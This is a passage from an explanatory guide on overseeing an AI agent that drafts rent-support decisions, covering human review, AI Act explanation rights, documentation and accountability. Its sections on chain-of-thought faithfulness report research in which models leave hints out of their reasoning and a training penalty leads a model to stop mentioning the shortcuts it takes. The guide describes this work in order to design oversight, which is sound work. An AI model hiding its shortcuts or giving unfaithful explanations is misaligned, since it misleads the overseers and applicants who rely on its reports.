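Some financial regulators have less confidence in case-by-case review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider retaining overall accountability more important. Regulated firms made a related argument at roundtables in late 2025. In its summary, the Bank of England (2026) recorded that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and that several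 participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The firms would also save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

The argument is strong where errors build up gradually. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 5% to 8%. A caseworker who reads 40 drafts a day will receive about three wrong ones instead of two, and she is unlikely to notice. Across the office, the number of wrong drafts rises from 100 to 160 a week, which an audit could detect. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to spot a malfunction than a physician under time pressure, because they can monitor results across many cases.

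Overall accountability does less to help someone whose case is wrong today. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights holds that a person's mere presence is not meaningful involvement, but it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argues that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with those best able to prevent it, and that technology companies are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

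The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly says that meaningful human involvement in using recruitment software must cover every candidate, not just the highest scorers. It also says that helping to design the scoring model isn't enough. By the same reasoning, a director who watches the agent's monthly error rate has not reviewed any individual applicant's refusal.

The benefits office needs both audits and caseworker review because they catch different mistakes. Audits can reveal that the agent has become worse, while a caseworker with the documents and ten minutes to check them can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant. If caseworkers fail the seeded-error test, the office gives them fewer drafts per shift or stops using the agent for the kind of case they miss most often, rather than adding a second sign-off from someone looking at the same screen.

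## Designing explanations and testing whether they are true and useful

The benefits agent attaches a reason to each draft so that a caseworker with ten minutes per draft knows which document to open first. Applicants and engineers need different explanations, as does an auditor, who may have to reconstruct the decision a year later, when the vendor has probably replaced the model.

*Designing AI Using a Human-Centered Approach* (2023), an editorial on explainable AI, cites Hoffman and colleagues, who treat an explanation more as an exchange than as a statement. An applicant should therefore be able to phone the office and ask a follow-up question.

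The double-counted payslip shows how much the kind of explanation matters. Suppose the office helps tenants whose monthly income averages €1,500 or less over three months. The applicant earned €1,150 in January, €1,100 in February and €1,200 in March, so her average is €1,150 and she qualifies. The agent counts March twice, so it divides €4,650 by three and gets €1,550.

### What Article 86 gives the applicant

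The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the article on explanations as it stood on 27 July 2026. An affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

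The office therefore has to answer her even though the vendor built the agent. It can't just tell her that an AI system assessed her application, because that leaves out the main elements of the decision.

The article sets no deadline or format for the explanation, and EU or national law can restrict the right. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A critique published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, since EU data protection law contains an equivalent right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry notes that people often need an explanation before they can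 claim compensation or go to court.

The office takes BEUC's reading as its standard and writes letters like this:

> We refused your application because we calculated your income as €1,550 a month, and the limit is €1,500. We added these payslips and divided by three: January €1,150, February €1,100, March €1,200, March €1,200. An AI system read your documents and drafted this decision. A caseworker checked and signed it. If a figure is wrong, you can phone or write to us, and a different caseworker will decide your case again.

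The applicant will probably notice the second March at once. If the caseworker signed without opening the payslips, the fourth sentence is false.

### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example from the refusal | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | "Add the payslips, divide by three, refuse above €1,500" | Anyone can redo the calculation | A mistake in reading the payslips |
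| Scores for each input's influence | Income accounts for 80% of the push towards refusal, household size for 20% | An engineer can see whether something irrelevant, such as a postcode, has an effect | Why the income figure is so high |
| A counterfactual | "With income 50 euros lower, the claim would have passed" | The applicant learns what would change the result | Whether the income figure is right |
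| Citations to the records used | "Income: payslips 1, 2, 3 and 3" | The caseworker can open the originals | Anything that influenced the agent without a citation |
| The model's written reasoning | "Found four payslips, total €4,650" | An engineer can look for the step that went wrong | Any influence the model didn't write down |

The counterfactual accurately describes the agent's behaviour but could still hurt the applicant. She might cut her hours to earn €50 less a month, even though she already qualified on her real income. Applicants should get a counterfactual only together with the figures it is based on.

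Influence scores come from tools such as LIME and SHAP. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as fitting a simple model that predicts how the complicated one behaves on cases close to the one being explained. The scores for one tenant may therefore be wrong for another in quite different circumstances. For an agent that reads whole documents, the engineer can get a cruder measure of influence by removing one document at a time and seeing whether the draft changes.

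Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can be appealing as an explanation because the system produces it while working, but it isn't always in ordinary language. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that when OpenAI reported on a misbehaving agent, it printed plain-language "translations" beside excerpts of the reasoning. Developers may also be reluctant to release the raw text, since competitors could train models on it. The office should ask the vendor whether it will get the reasoning itself or a summary.

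### Changing the factor that the explanation names

A faithful explanation names what in fact determined the output, so a tester can check it by intervening:

1. She takes a refusal and notes the factor that the explanation gives, such as income.
2. She changes only that factor, by enough to cross the limit, and runs the case again. The refusal should become an award.
3. She restores the file and changes something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's surname or the order of the documents. The refusal should stand.

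The test works best on refusals made for a single reason. If the applicant also failed to send a tenancy agreement, correcting the income figure won't produce an award, even though the explanation may have been right about the income.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. No single test detects all three, so written reasoning needs more than one.

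| What may be wrong | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settled on its answer first and wrote a justification afterwards | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Delete or alter steps, and see whether the answer changes as it should |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether the model does worse |

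The benefits office can run the planted-cue test itself. The other two tests require editing the model's reasoning midway, so the vendor or the model's developer should run them. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of tests.

### Planting a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints added to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

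Young tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it was not reliably higher for larger models.

Two of the hints resemble an earlier refusal and a doctor's letter, both of which may appear in a real benefits file, so the office should test these influences first. The reasoning acknowledged the hint only 35.5% of the time when it was that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and 53.9% of the time when it was a Stanford professor's opinion.

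DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method can also make a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while an AI judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint found it in 53.9% of the same cases. A vendor who quotes a faithfulness score should therefore also supply the hints and the scoring rule.

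Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user would read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. The applicant receives the letter but not the reasoning, so the office has to run the test on the letter.

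*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is reasonable in some cases. For example, a hint such as an earlier refusal might prompt the agent to recheck the bank statements and find undeclared income. If its reasoning then describes that income correctly, it has given the real ground for the decision and left out only what prompted the search. A tester can reduce this problem by planting hints in files that contain no ground for refusal.

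Written reasoning is more dependable when the model can't do the task without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends this finding to eleven models, but cautions that nobody had told the models to conceal anything and that training them against a monitor may make their reasoning less monitorable. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models and can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Averaging three payslips is presumably one of those tasks, so the agent's written reasoning is weak evidence about this refusal.

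### Why nobody should penalise the written reasoning

The obvious response to an embarrassing admission in an agent's reasoning, such as "I'll skip the last page to save time", is to train the model not to write such things. Google has published figures on the effects of this kind of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report.

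During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

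Google's rule is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The benefits office can put this rule in its contract, so that if the reasoning shows the agent skipped a page, the vendor has to make the agent read the page. The office can also apply the rule to its own staff by not letting caseworkers mark the reasoning itself as bad if the vendor trains on their ratings.

Penalising only a model's final answer may still make its reasoning less informative. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model when its final answer mentioned a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning. An office that trains its agent to write reassuring letters could therefore also remove signs of problems from the agent's reasoning, where an engineer would have the best chance of finding them.

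### Whether the explanation helps anyone

A faithful explanation can be useless, for example because it runs to nine pages. The usual test of usefulness is whether a reader can predict what the system will do next. The reader sees one case with the system's answer and guesses its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues, who treat this as a measure of faithfulness too, express the result as a share of the improvement that was possible:

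gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers guess right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records on subjects such as heart disease and income. The cases in each pair differed in at most two details. Other AI models predicted the tested models' answers, and explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 11% to 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason for the office not to buy a second model to write more polished letters about the first one's decisions.

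Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The benefits office should also expect some explanations to be clear and plausible but wrong about what the system will do.

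In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) included people among the predictors and found that explanations improved their accuracy too. They also used AI judges to compare step-by-step reasoning with a short justification written after the answer. The short justifications did slightly better. For the weaker judge, the average improvement was 31.5 percentage points with short justifications and 30.2 with step-by-step reasoning. So a caseworker may not need the agent's full reasoning, although an engineer still will. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to compare influence scores put into words with the reasons a model writes itself. The office could use this design to choose between two explanations that a vendor offers.

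An explanation can help people predict an agent's decisions without helping them spot its errors. A caseworker who reads "refused because income is €1,550" can predict that the agent will refuse the next applicant with that income, but may not notice that the figure is wrong. The office therefore needs to test separately whether explanations help caseworkers spot errors and whether they help applicants appeal.

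### When explanations increase over-reliance

An explanation can worsen automation bias by making a wrong answer more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people do three kinds of task with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 participants solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes pointed to the wrong exit. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. The researchers propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

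Both experiments are some years old and used artificial tasks, so they can't show what will happen in a benefits office. They do suggest starting with the explanation that is quickest to check. A list of four payslips, each with a link to the scan, takes perhaps a minute to check, while a fluent paragraph about the applicant's finances takes as long to verify as the draft itself.

The office can use its existing 300 seeded errors to test whether the explanation helps caseworkers catch errors. It shows the explanation with a random half of them and not with the rest, so that every caseworker gets some of each. Suppose caseworkers catch 120 of 150 errors with the explanation and 105 of 150 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to just under 20. Differences between caseworkers could widen that interval, so this would be fairly weak evidence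 that the explanation helps. If the figures were reversed, the office should remove the explanation from caseworkers' screens.

### Whether grave decisions need a readable model

Some researchers would avoid most of this testing by keeping opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would be a copy of it. She also argued that interpretable models often perform about as well as opaque ones when the data are in tables with meaningful columns. If that is true of a particular decision, the public gains little from using an opaque model.

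The philosopher Alex John London replied with the example of medicine, where doctors have long prescribed treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He thinks explaining how a system reaches its results can matter less than verifying that the results are accurate. On this view, a readable model that makes more mistakes is a poor choice. If a readable program misread 10% of 400 daily applications and an opaque one misread 2%, the readable program would get 40 wrong each day and the opaque one 8.

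London's argument is strong where accuracy is easy to verify. A hospital can usually find out whether a patient recovered. But when the office wrongly refuses a tenant and she gives up, it learns of the mistake only if an auditor picks her file. Even if the accuracy figure is excellent, she can't tell from it whether she is one of the eight.

Dividing the work resolves much of the dispute in the benefits office. The income rules are already written down, so ordinary software can apply them with no loss of accuracy, and its explanation of the calculation will be exact. The AI model only has to read the payslips, a task at which opaque models are far better than readable ones, and a caseworker can check the result against the scans. Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, similarly had a language model translate each question into a short program, then ran the program.

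This works only for questions that someone can translate into rules. If the agent drafts an answer to a question that can't be translated, such as whether a tenant had good cause to leave her job, the office has neither a readable model nor an easy way to measure accuracy. It is better to leave such questions to a caseworker from the start.

### Four items for the checklist

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
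|---|---|---|---|
| The reason in the letter decided the case | In 300 past refusals with a single ground, a tester corrects the factor that the letter names | The draft becomes an award all 300 times | The agent may not draft refusals |
| Nothing influences a decision silently | A tester adds an earlier caseworker's note recommending refusal to 300 files that deserve an award | No draft becomes a refusal unless the letter mentions the note | The agent no longer sees earlier notes |
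| An applicant can contest a refusal | 100 volunteers each read one letter containing a mistake, along with the applicant's own papers | At least 84 find the mistake and name the document that proves it | The office rewrites the letter and tries it on new volunteers |
| Explanations help caseworkers catch errors | Caseworkers see explanations with half of 300 seeded errors | The whole 95% interval for the difference in catch rate is above zero | Caseworkers see the documents without the explanation |

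The head of benefits is responsible for all four tests. The office runs the first three before the agent drafts its first real refusal, and the last during the first three months of use. It repeats them whenever the vendor changes the model. The mark of 84 puts the lower end of the Wilson interval just above 75%. The volunteers come from tenants' groups because the office's own staff know too well where to look.

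The item on silent influence counts silent changes among all 300 files, whereas Young counted disclosures only among the cases that a hint had changed. The office does this because a disclosure rate may rest on too few cases to be precise. If the note changed 30 drafts and the letters mentioned it in 29, the disclosure rate would be 97%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 83% to 99%. With no silent changes in 300 files, the office can say that such a note silently changes fewer than about 1% of decisions on files like these. Any draft that the note changes goes back to the vendor, even if the letter mentions the note, because an old opinion is not a reason to refuse someone who qualifies.

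## Documenting risks and limitations

A refusal letter explains a single decision. Caseworkers, auditors and the people who approve the agent's launch also need to know where the agent tends to go wrong, so the office and the vendor write this down before release.

| What to write down | Who needs it most | Example for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Caseworkers | Drafts decisions on rent support, never on disability claims |
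| Known failures, with measured rates | Caseworkers | Misreads about 13% of handwritten income statements |
| Groups and conditions tested and not tested | Auditors | 200 statements in pen, none in pencil |
| Remaining risks and who accepted them | The city council, and anyone the agent harms later | The head of benefits accepts about two wrong refusals a month from misread handwriting |

Teams can easily leave out the conditions they never tested, and readers may then assume the system works in them. The entry should also give the number of cases tested, because a system that correctly read all 12 childminders' income statements in a test could still have a failure rate of up to 22%.

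The person who accepts a remaining risk must have the power to refuse it, so the entry for that risk names the head of benefits rather than a project manager at the vendor.

### From datasheets to system cards

Teams can document risks and limitations in an existing format, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 to describe the data behind a model. Model cards, introduced in 2019, describe the trained model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards cover the model and the software around it, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris proposed a version in 2022 for AI-based decisions in public policy. Developers now commonly publish their pre-release test results in a model card or system card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Impact assessment reports describe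 a system's effects on people, and *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) presents a format for these reports developed with practitioners.

The benefits office needs a system card because the developer of the underlying model can't know that cleaners in this city bring in income statements on lined paper. Its entries also have to be specific. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) points out that a model card may note limitations only in prose and for the system as a whole. A caseworker can't tell from such a card whether a limitation affects the file in front of her.

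### What the AI Act requires in writing

The AI Act calls for two documents with different readers. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider has to draw up technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can assess whether the system complies. The contents, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists, include:

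- the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones
- the main design choices and any trade-offs
- datasheets on the training data, where relevant
- limitations in performance, with accuracy for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- foreseeable unintended outcomes
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

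Smaller companies may supply these in a simplified form. Spain's AESIA has published a guide to writing and keeping the documentation.

The second document, the instructions for use, goes to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires it to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The provider must also describe the human oversight measures and necessary maintenance, but must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

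Handwriting affects accuracy, so the vendor would have to mention it. But neither article entitles the office to the technical documentation. Without the signed test reports, the office could see an accuracy figure without knowing which documents the vendor had tested, so it asks for the reports in its contract. The lists also don't expressly cover who accepted the remaining risks, so the office keeps that record itself.

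### A limitation that a caseworker can use

The vendor's draft instructions contain the sentence "The agent may make mistakes when reading documents." Nobody could prove this wrong, and a caseworker with 36 drafts to check can't tell from it which ones need more care.

A tester therefore takes 200 handwritten income statements and 600 printed payslips from past cases and compares the agent's readings with the correct amounts. The office replaces the vendor's sentence with this:

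> When an income statement is handwritten, the agent misreads the monthly income about 13% of the time (26 of 200 statements, 95% interval 9% to 18%). For printed payslips the rate is about 1% (6 of 600). It usually misreads a 1 as a 7, so €1,150 becomes €1,750. In 11 of the 200 handwritten cases, the agent would have refused someone who qualified. Before you open the draft, read the amount on the scan and type it in yourself. The handwritten statements we tested were all in pen. If a statement is in pencil, decide the case without the agent. These results are for version 4.2, tested on 16 November 2026.

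A caseworker can recognise the condition at a glance and knows what to do about it. The office can also use the rate and the consequence to work out whether the instruction is worth the time it takes. If 40 of the day's 400 applications include a handwritten statement, typing in the amounts takes perhaps 40 minutes. Without that step, the agent would draft about two wrong refusals a day (40 × 11 ÷ 200 = 2.2). If the agent misread 40% of handwritten statements, the office would exclude them altogether instead of relying on a warning.

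Documenting a limitation doesn't protect anyone by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to design documentation that reliably reduces risk rather than only adding transparency. Few caseworkers will remember page 31 of a manual, so the office's software shows the statement only when a file contains handwriting, and keeps the draft closed until the caseworker has typed an amount.

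Suppose tests with deliberately planted errors show that the wrong amount still goes undetected in one case in twenty. The head of benefits accepts the resulting risk of about two wrong refusals over twenty working days. Her acceptance lapses after six months, when she has to review the figures again.

The checklist item for this instruction tests whether people can follow it. Ten caseworkers each receive twenty files, five of which contain a statement written in pencil. The item passes only if they set the agent's draft aside in all 50 cases. If it fails, the software blocks drafts for files with handwritten statements until the office has rewritten the instruction and tested it on other caseworkers.

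### How complete published documentation is

Buyers of AI agents can't count on finding statements like this. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and across all the agents, 135 of these 240 entries were empty. For agents that automate work inside businesses, the type closest to the office's, 66% of these entries were empty. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, while others relied on documentation for the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that model-only documentation may give buyers false assurance, because behaviour that matters for safety also depends on an agent's tools, memory and planning.

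An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests, since the researchers used only public information. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. A buyer with a contract to offer may get more information from a vendor.

Documentation of the underlying models is patchy too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each disclosure separately and agreed 89% of the time.

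The average had been 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a buyer can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

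*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an older and much larger study, used keywords to search 32,111 model cards from 2022 or earlier on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the top 100 cards, 39% covered limitations, and about 89% of those sections included a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't tell users under what conditions the model fails or how often.

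More recent findings are mixed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Its methods differ too much from those of Liang and colleagues to show a trend. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026) examined machine-readable inventories of model components and still found major gaps in limitations and safety information.

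All these studies mainly measure whether information is present, so a limitations section that says only "The agent may make mistakes" could count as complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of good testing, even though it measures only how fully they reported.

### Failures that nobody has found

No one can list an unknown failure, but the office can estimate roughly how many kinds it has missed. Two testers search separately. The first finds 12 kinds of failure and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second tester therefore found half of the first tester's list. If she also found half of all the failures there are, the total is about 20:

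estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the testers found 16 different kinds of failure, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for both testers to find, which is likely when the testers come from the same team and try the same things.

An independent tester can help with this, probably one who has never seen the vendor's own test cases. The tester needs the agent as the office will run it, with the same tools and rules, because results for the model alone may not apply to the agent. The office chooses and pays the tester, since someone who depends on the vendor for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Such testing still seems rare. Staufer and colleagues found public evidence of it for only three of the 30 agents they studied.

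Even a good tester will miss failures that appear only across thousands of real applications. Appeals, audits and the records the agent keeps while it runs will reveal some of these, and the office assigns one person to add each new failure to the document within a week.

### Documents that outlast the model

The 13% rate was measured on version 4.2. If the vendor replaces the model in January, the agent may read handwriting better or worse, but the sentence on the caseworker's screen will look just as authoritative. The office therefore withdraws every measured rate when the model changes. The agent may not draft decisions from handwritten statements until someone has repeated the test.

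When the office repeats the test after an update, running the same 200 statements through both versions gives a clearer answer than testing the new version on a fresh set. Suppose the old version misread 26 of 200 statements and the new one misreads 40. With a fresh set, the 95% interval for the difference of 7 percentage points would run from just below 0 to about 14, so the update might have changed nothing. But suppose both versions read the same statements, and the new one misreads 18 that the old one read correctly and correctly reads 4 that the old one misread. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 200, so the office can be fairly sure that the update made things worse.

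The same statements lose their value if the vendor gets hold of them and tunes the agent to them, so the office keeps them to itself and replaces some every year.

To re-test after a change, the office also has to know that the change happened. Wan and colleagues include a public change log and a protocol for new versions among their indicators, and the office can require both from its vendor. But the vendor may rent the model from a cloud company and learn of a change late. As a precaution, the office runs 20 of its statements through the agent each week, which would reveal a sudden collapse in performance but not a decline of a few points. Changes the office makes also require re-testing. If it starts accepting phone photos of payslips, the old rate for printed payslips doesn't apply to the photos.

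### What suppliers keep to themselves

The vendor can pass on only what it knows. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the office's vendor probably didn't build the model that misreads the handwriting.

The European Commission's *Article 25* addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Such an agreement may be hard to get in practice. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a provider may have a contract with a cloud company but none with the model's developer. An agent may also call an outside web service whose owner does not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr adds that suppliers who find the demands unclear or excessive might refuse to serve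 high-risk uses. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and suppliers have an interest in narrow duties, but the missing contracts are a practical problem regardless of that interest.

An office that adapts a general-purpose assistant on its own could be worse off. If it used the assistant to decide benefit claims, the law would treat the office as the provider. The company behind the assistant would normally have to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The office should therefore read the terms of use first.

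Testing from the outside partly makes up for information the supplier hasn't given. The office measured the 13% without knowing anything about the model's training, but it can't learn this way why the agent confuses a 1 with a 7, or which other documents will cause the same trouble. When a supplier hasn't answered a question, the office lists it as unanswered among the limitations, so that an auditor doesn't assume someone checked.

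### Reasons to stay vague

A vendor that publishes a 13% error rate gives competitors and applicants' lawyers a figure to use against it, while a rival that never measured its own product can truthfully say it knows of no such problem. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low rank in their index but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Only 7 of the 23 companies they approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 the year before. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

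Openness about a model may sometimes increase its use. A member of Liang and colleagues' team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. But those models are free to download, and a vendor bidding for a city contract may expect to lose the sale if it discloses its system's limitations.

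The office's contract makes the vendor pay to fix any failure it knew about but left out of the documentation, but not failures it documented with a rate. The vendor could respond by burying serious limitations in a list of 300 trivial ones, so the office asks for them in order of harm and repeats five of the measurements, chosen at random. Suppose the vendor reports that the system misreads 1% of payslips, and the office finds 6 errors in 100. If the reported rate were correct, a result at least that bad would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tests.

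Finally, the office treats reading any type of document as an excluded use until the agent's error rate on that type has been measured. If the vendor wants its agent to read tenancy agreements, it has to find out how often the agent misreads them.

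## Assigning responsibility, keeping logs and handling appeals

Even if the office documents the agent's weaknesses well, the agent will sometimes wrong someone, and a person or organisation must then answer for it. Accountability is hard to put on a checklist because people mean so many things by it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term.

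They are mainly interested in software agents that answer to one another, but they find a common structure in the human institutions they survey. One party answers to another for a particular task. It gives an account of what it did, then the other party questions it, judges its conduct and may demand a remedy. None of this works if the party answering had no power over the outcome or kept no records. The office therefore divides accountability into five parts that it can test separately.

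| Part | Test for the benefits agent | How it can pass on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| A named person with power over the system | After an unannounced evening call, the head of benefits withdraws the agent's permission to suspend payments within ten minutes | The policy names her, but only the vendor can change permissions |
| A duty to explain | She answers a written question about any decision within five working days, and then answers follow-up questions | She sends forty pages of log |
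| Records | An outsider reconstructs ten decisions of each type from the log | Staff fill the gaps from memory |
| A way to object | A tenant without a phone or internet access gets her case decided again | The appeal form is only online |
| A remedy | A wrongly stopped payment reaches the tenant within one working day | The office corrects the file, but the money waits for the next monthly run |

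The first row names one person because the tester wouldn't know whom to call if the office named a committee. Cranefield and Oren describe a common management chart on which several people may work on an activity, but exactly one is accountable for it and has the authority to say yes or no.

The last row matters most to the tenant. An office that publishes its error rates but never has to answer questions is transparent without being accountable. If it has to answer but nobody can make it pay compensation or change anything, Fox, cited by Cranefield and Oren, considers its accountability soft.

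### Who answers for a wrongly suspended payment

Suppose the vendor has built the approval step that the office demanded, so the agent proposes suspensions and two caseworkers must approve each one. A tenant who started a cleaning job in September submits three payslips. She earned €1,150 each month, but each payslip also shows her total pay since she started: €1,150, €2,300 and €3,450. The agent reads the totals as monthly pay and calculates an average of €2,300, above the €1,500 limit. Both caseworkers approve the suspension, and her rent support doesn't arrive.

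| Party | What it did | Its defence | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Released an update that makes this mistake more often | It sells a general model and didn't know that anyone used it to read payslips | Announcing updates in time for the vendor to test them |
| Vendor (provider) | Installed the update without repeating its payslip tests | The office approves every suspension | Testing each version, and showing reviewers what they need |
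| Benefits office (deployer) | Accepted an approval screen that shows the average but not the payslips | The vendor designed the screen | The decision, the money and the caseworkers' working conditions |
| Caseworkers | Approved the suspension | Nothing on the screen looked wrong | Using the time and documents they had |

Each party's defence is partly true, so each can blame another. Researchers call the result a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people and robot swarms in emergencies, describes four kinds that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished. In one, nobody deserves the blame. In two others, nobody can explain to those affected or to the public why the harm happened. In the fourth, nobody was in a position to prevent it.

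The office can address the fourth in advance through a contract that forbids the vendor to install an update until a named engineer has repeated the payslip tests and sent the office the results. The tenant shouldn't have to wait for the others to finish arguing. The office stopped her money, so it restores the payment first and then recovers its costs from the vendor.

### How the caseworkers end up with the blame

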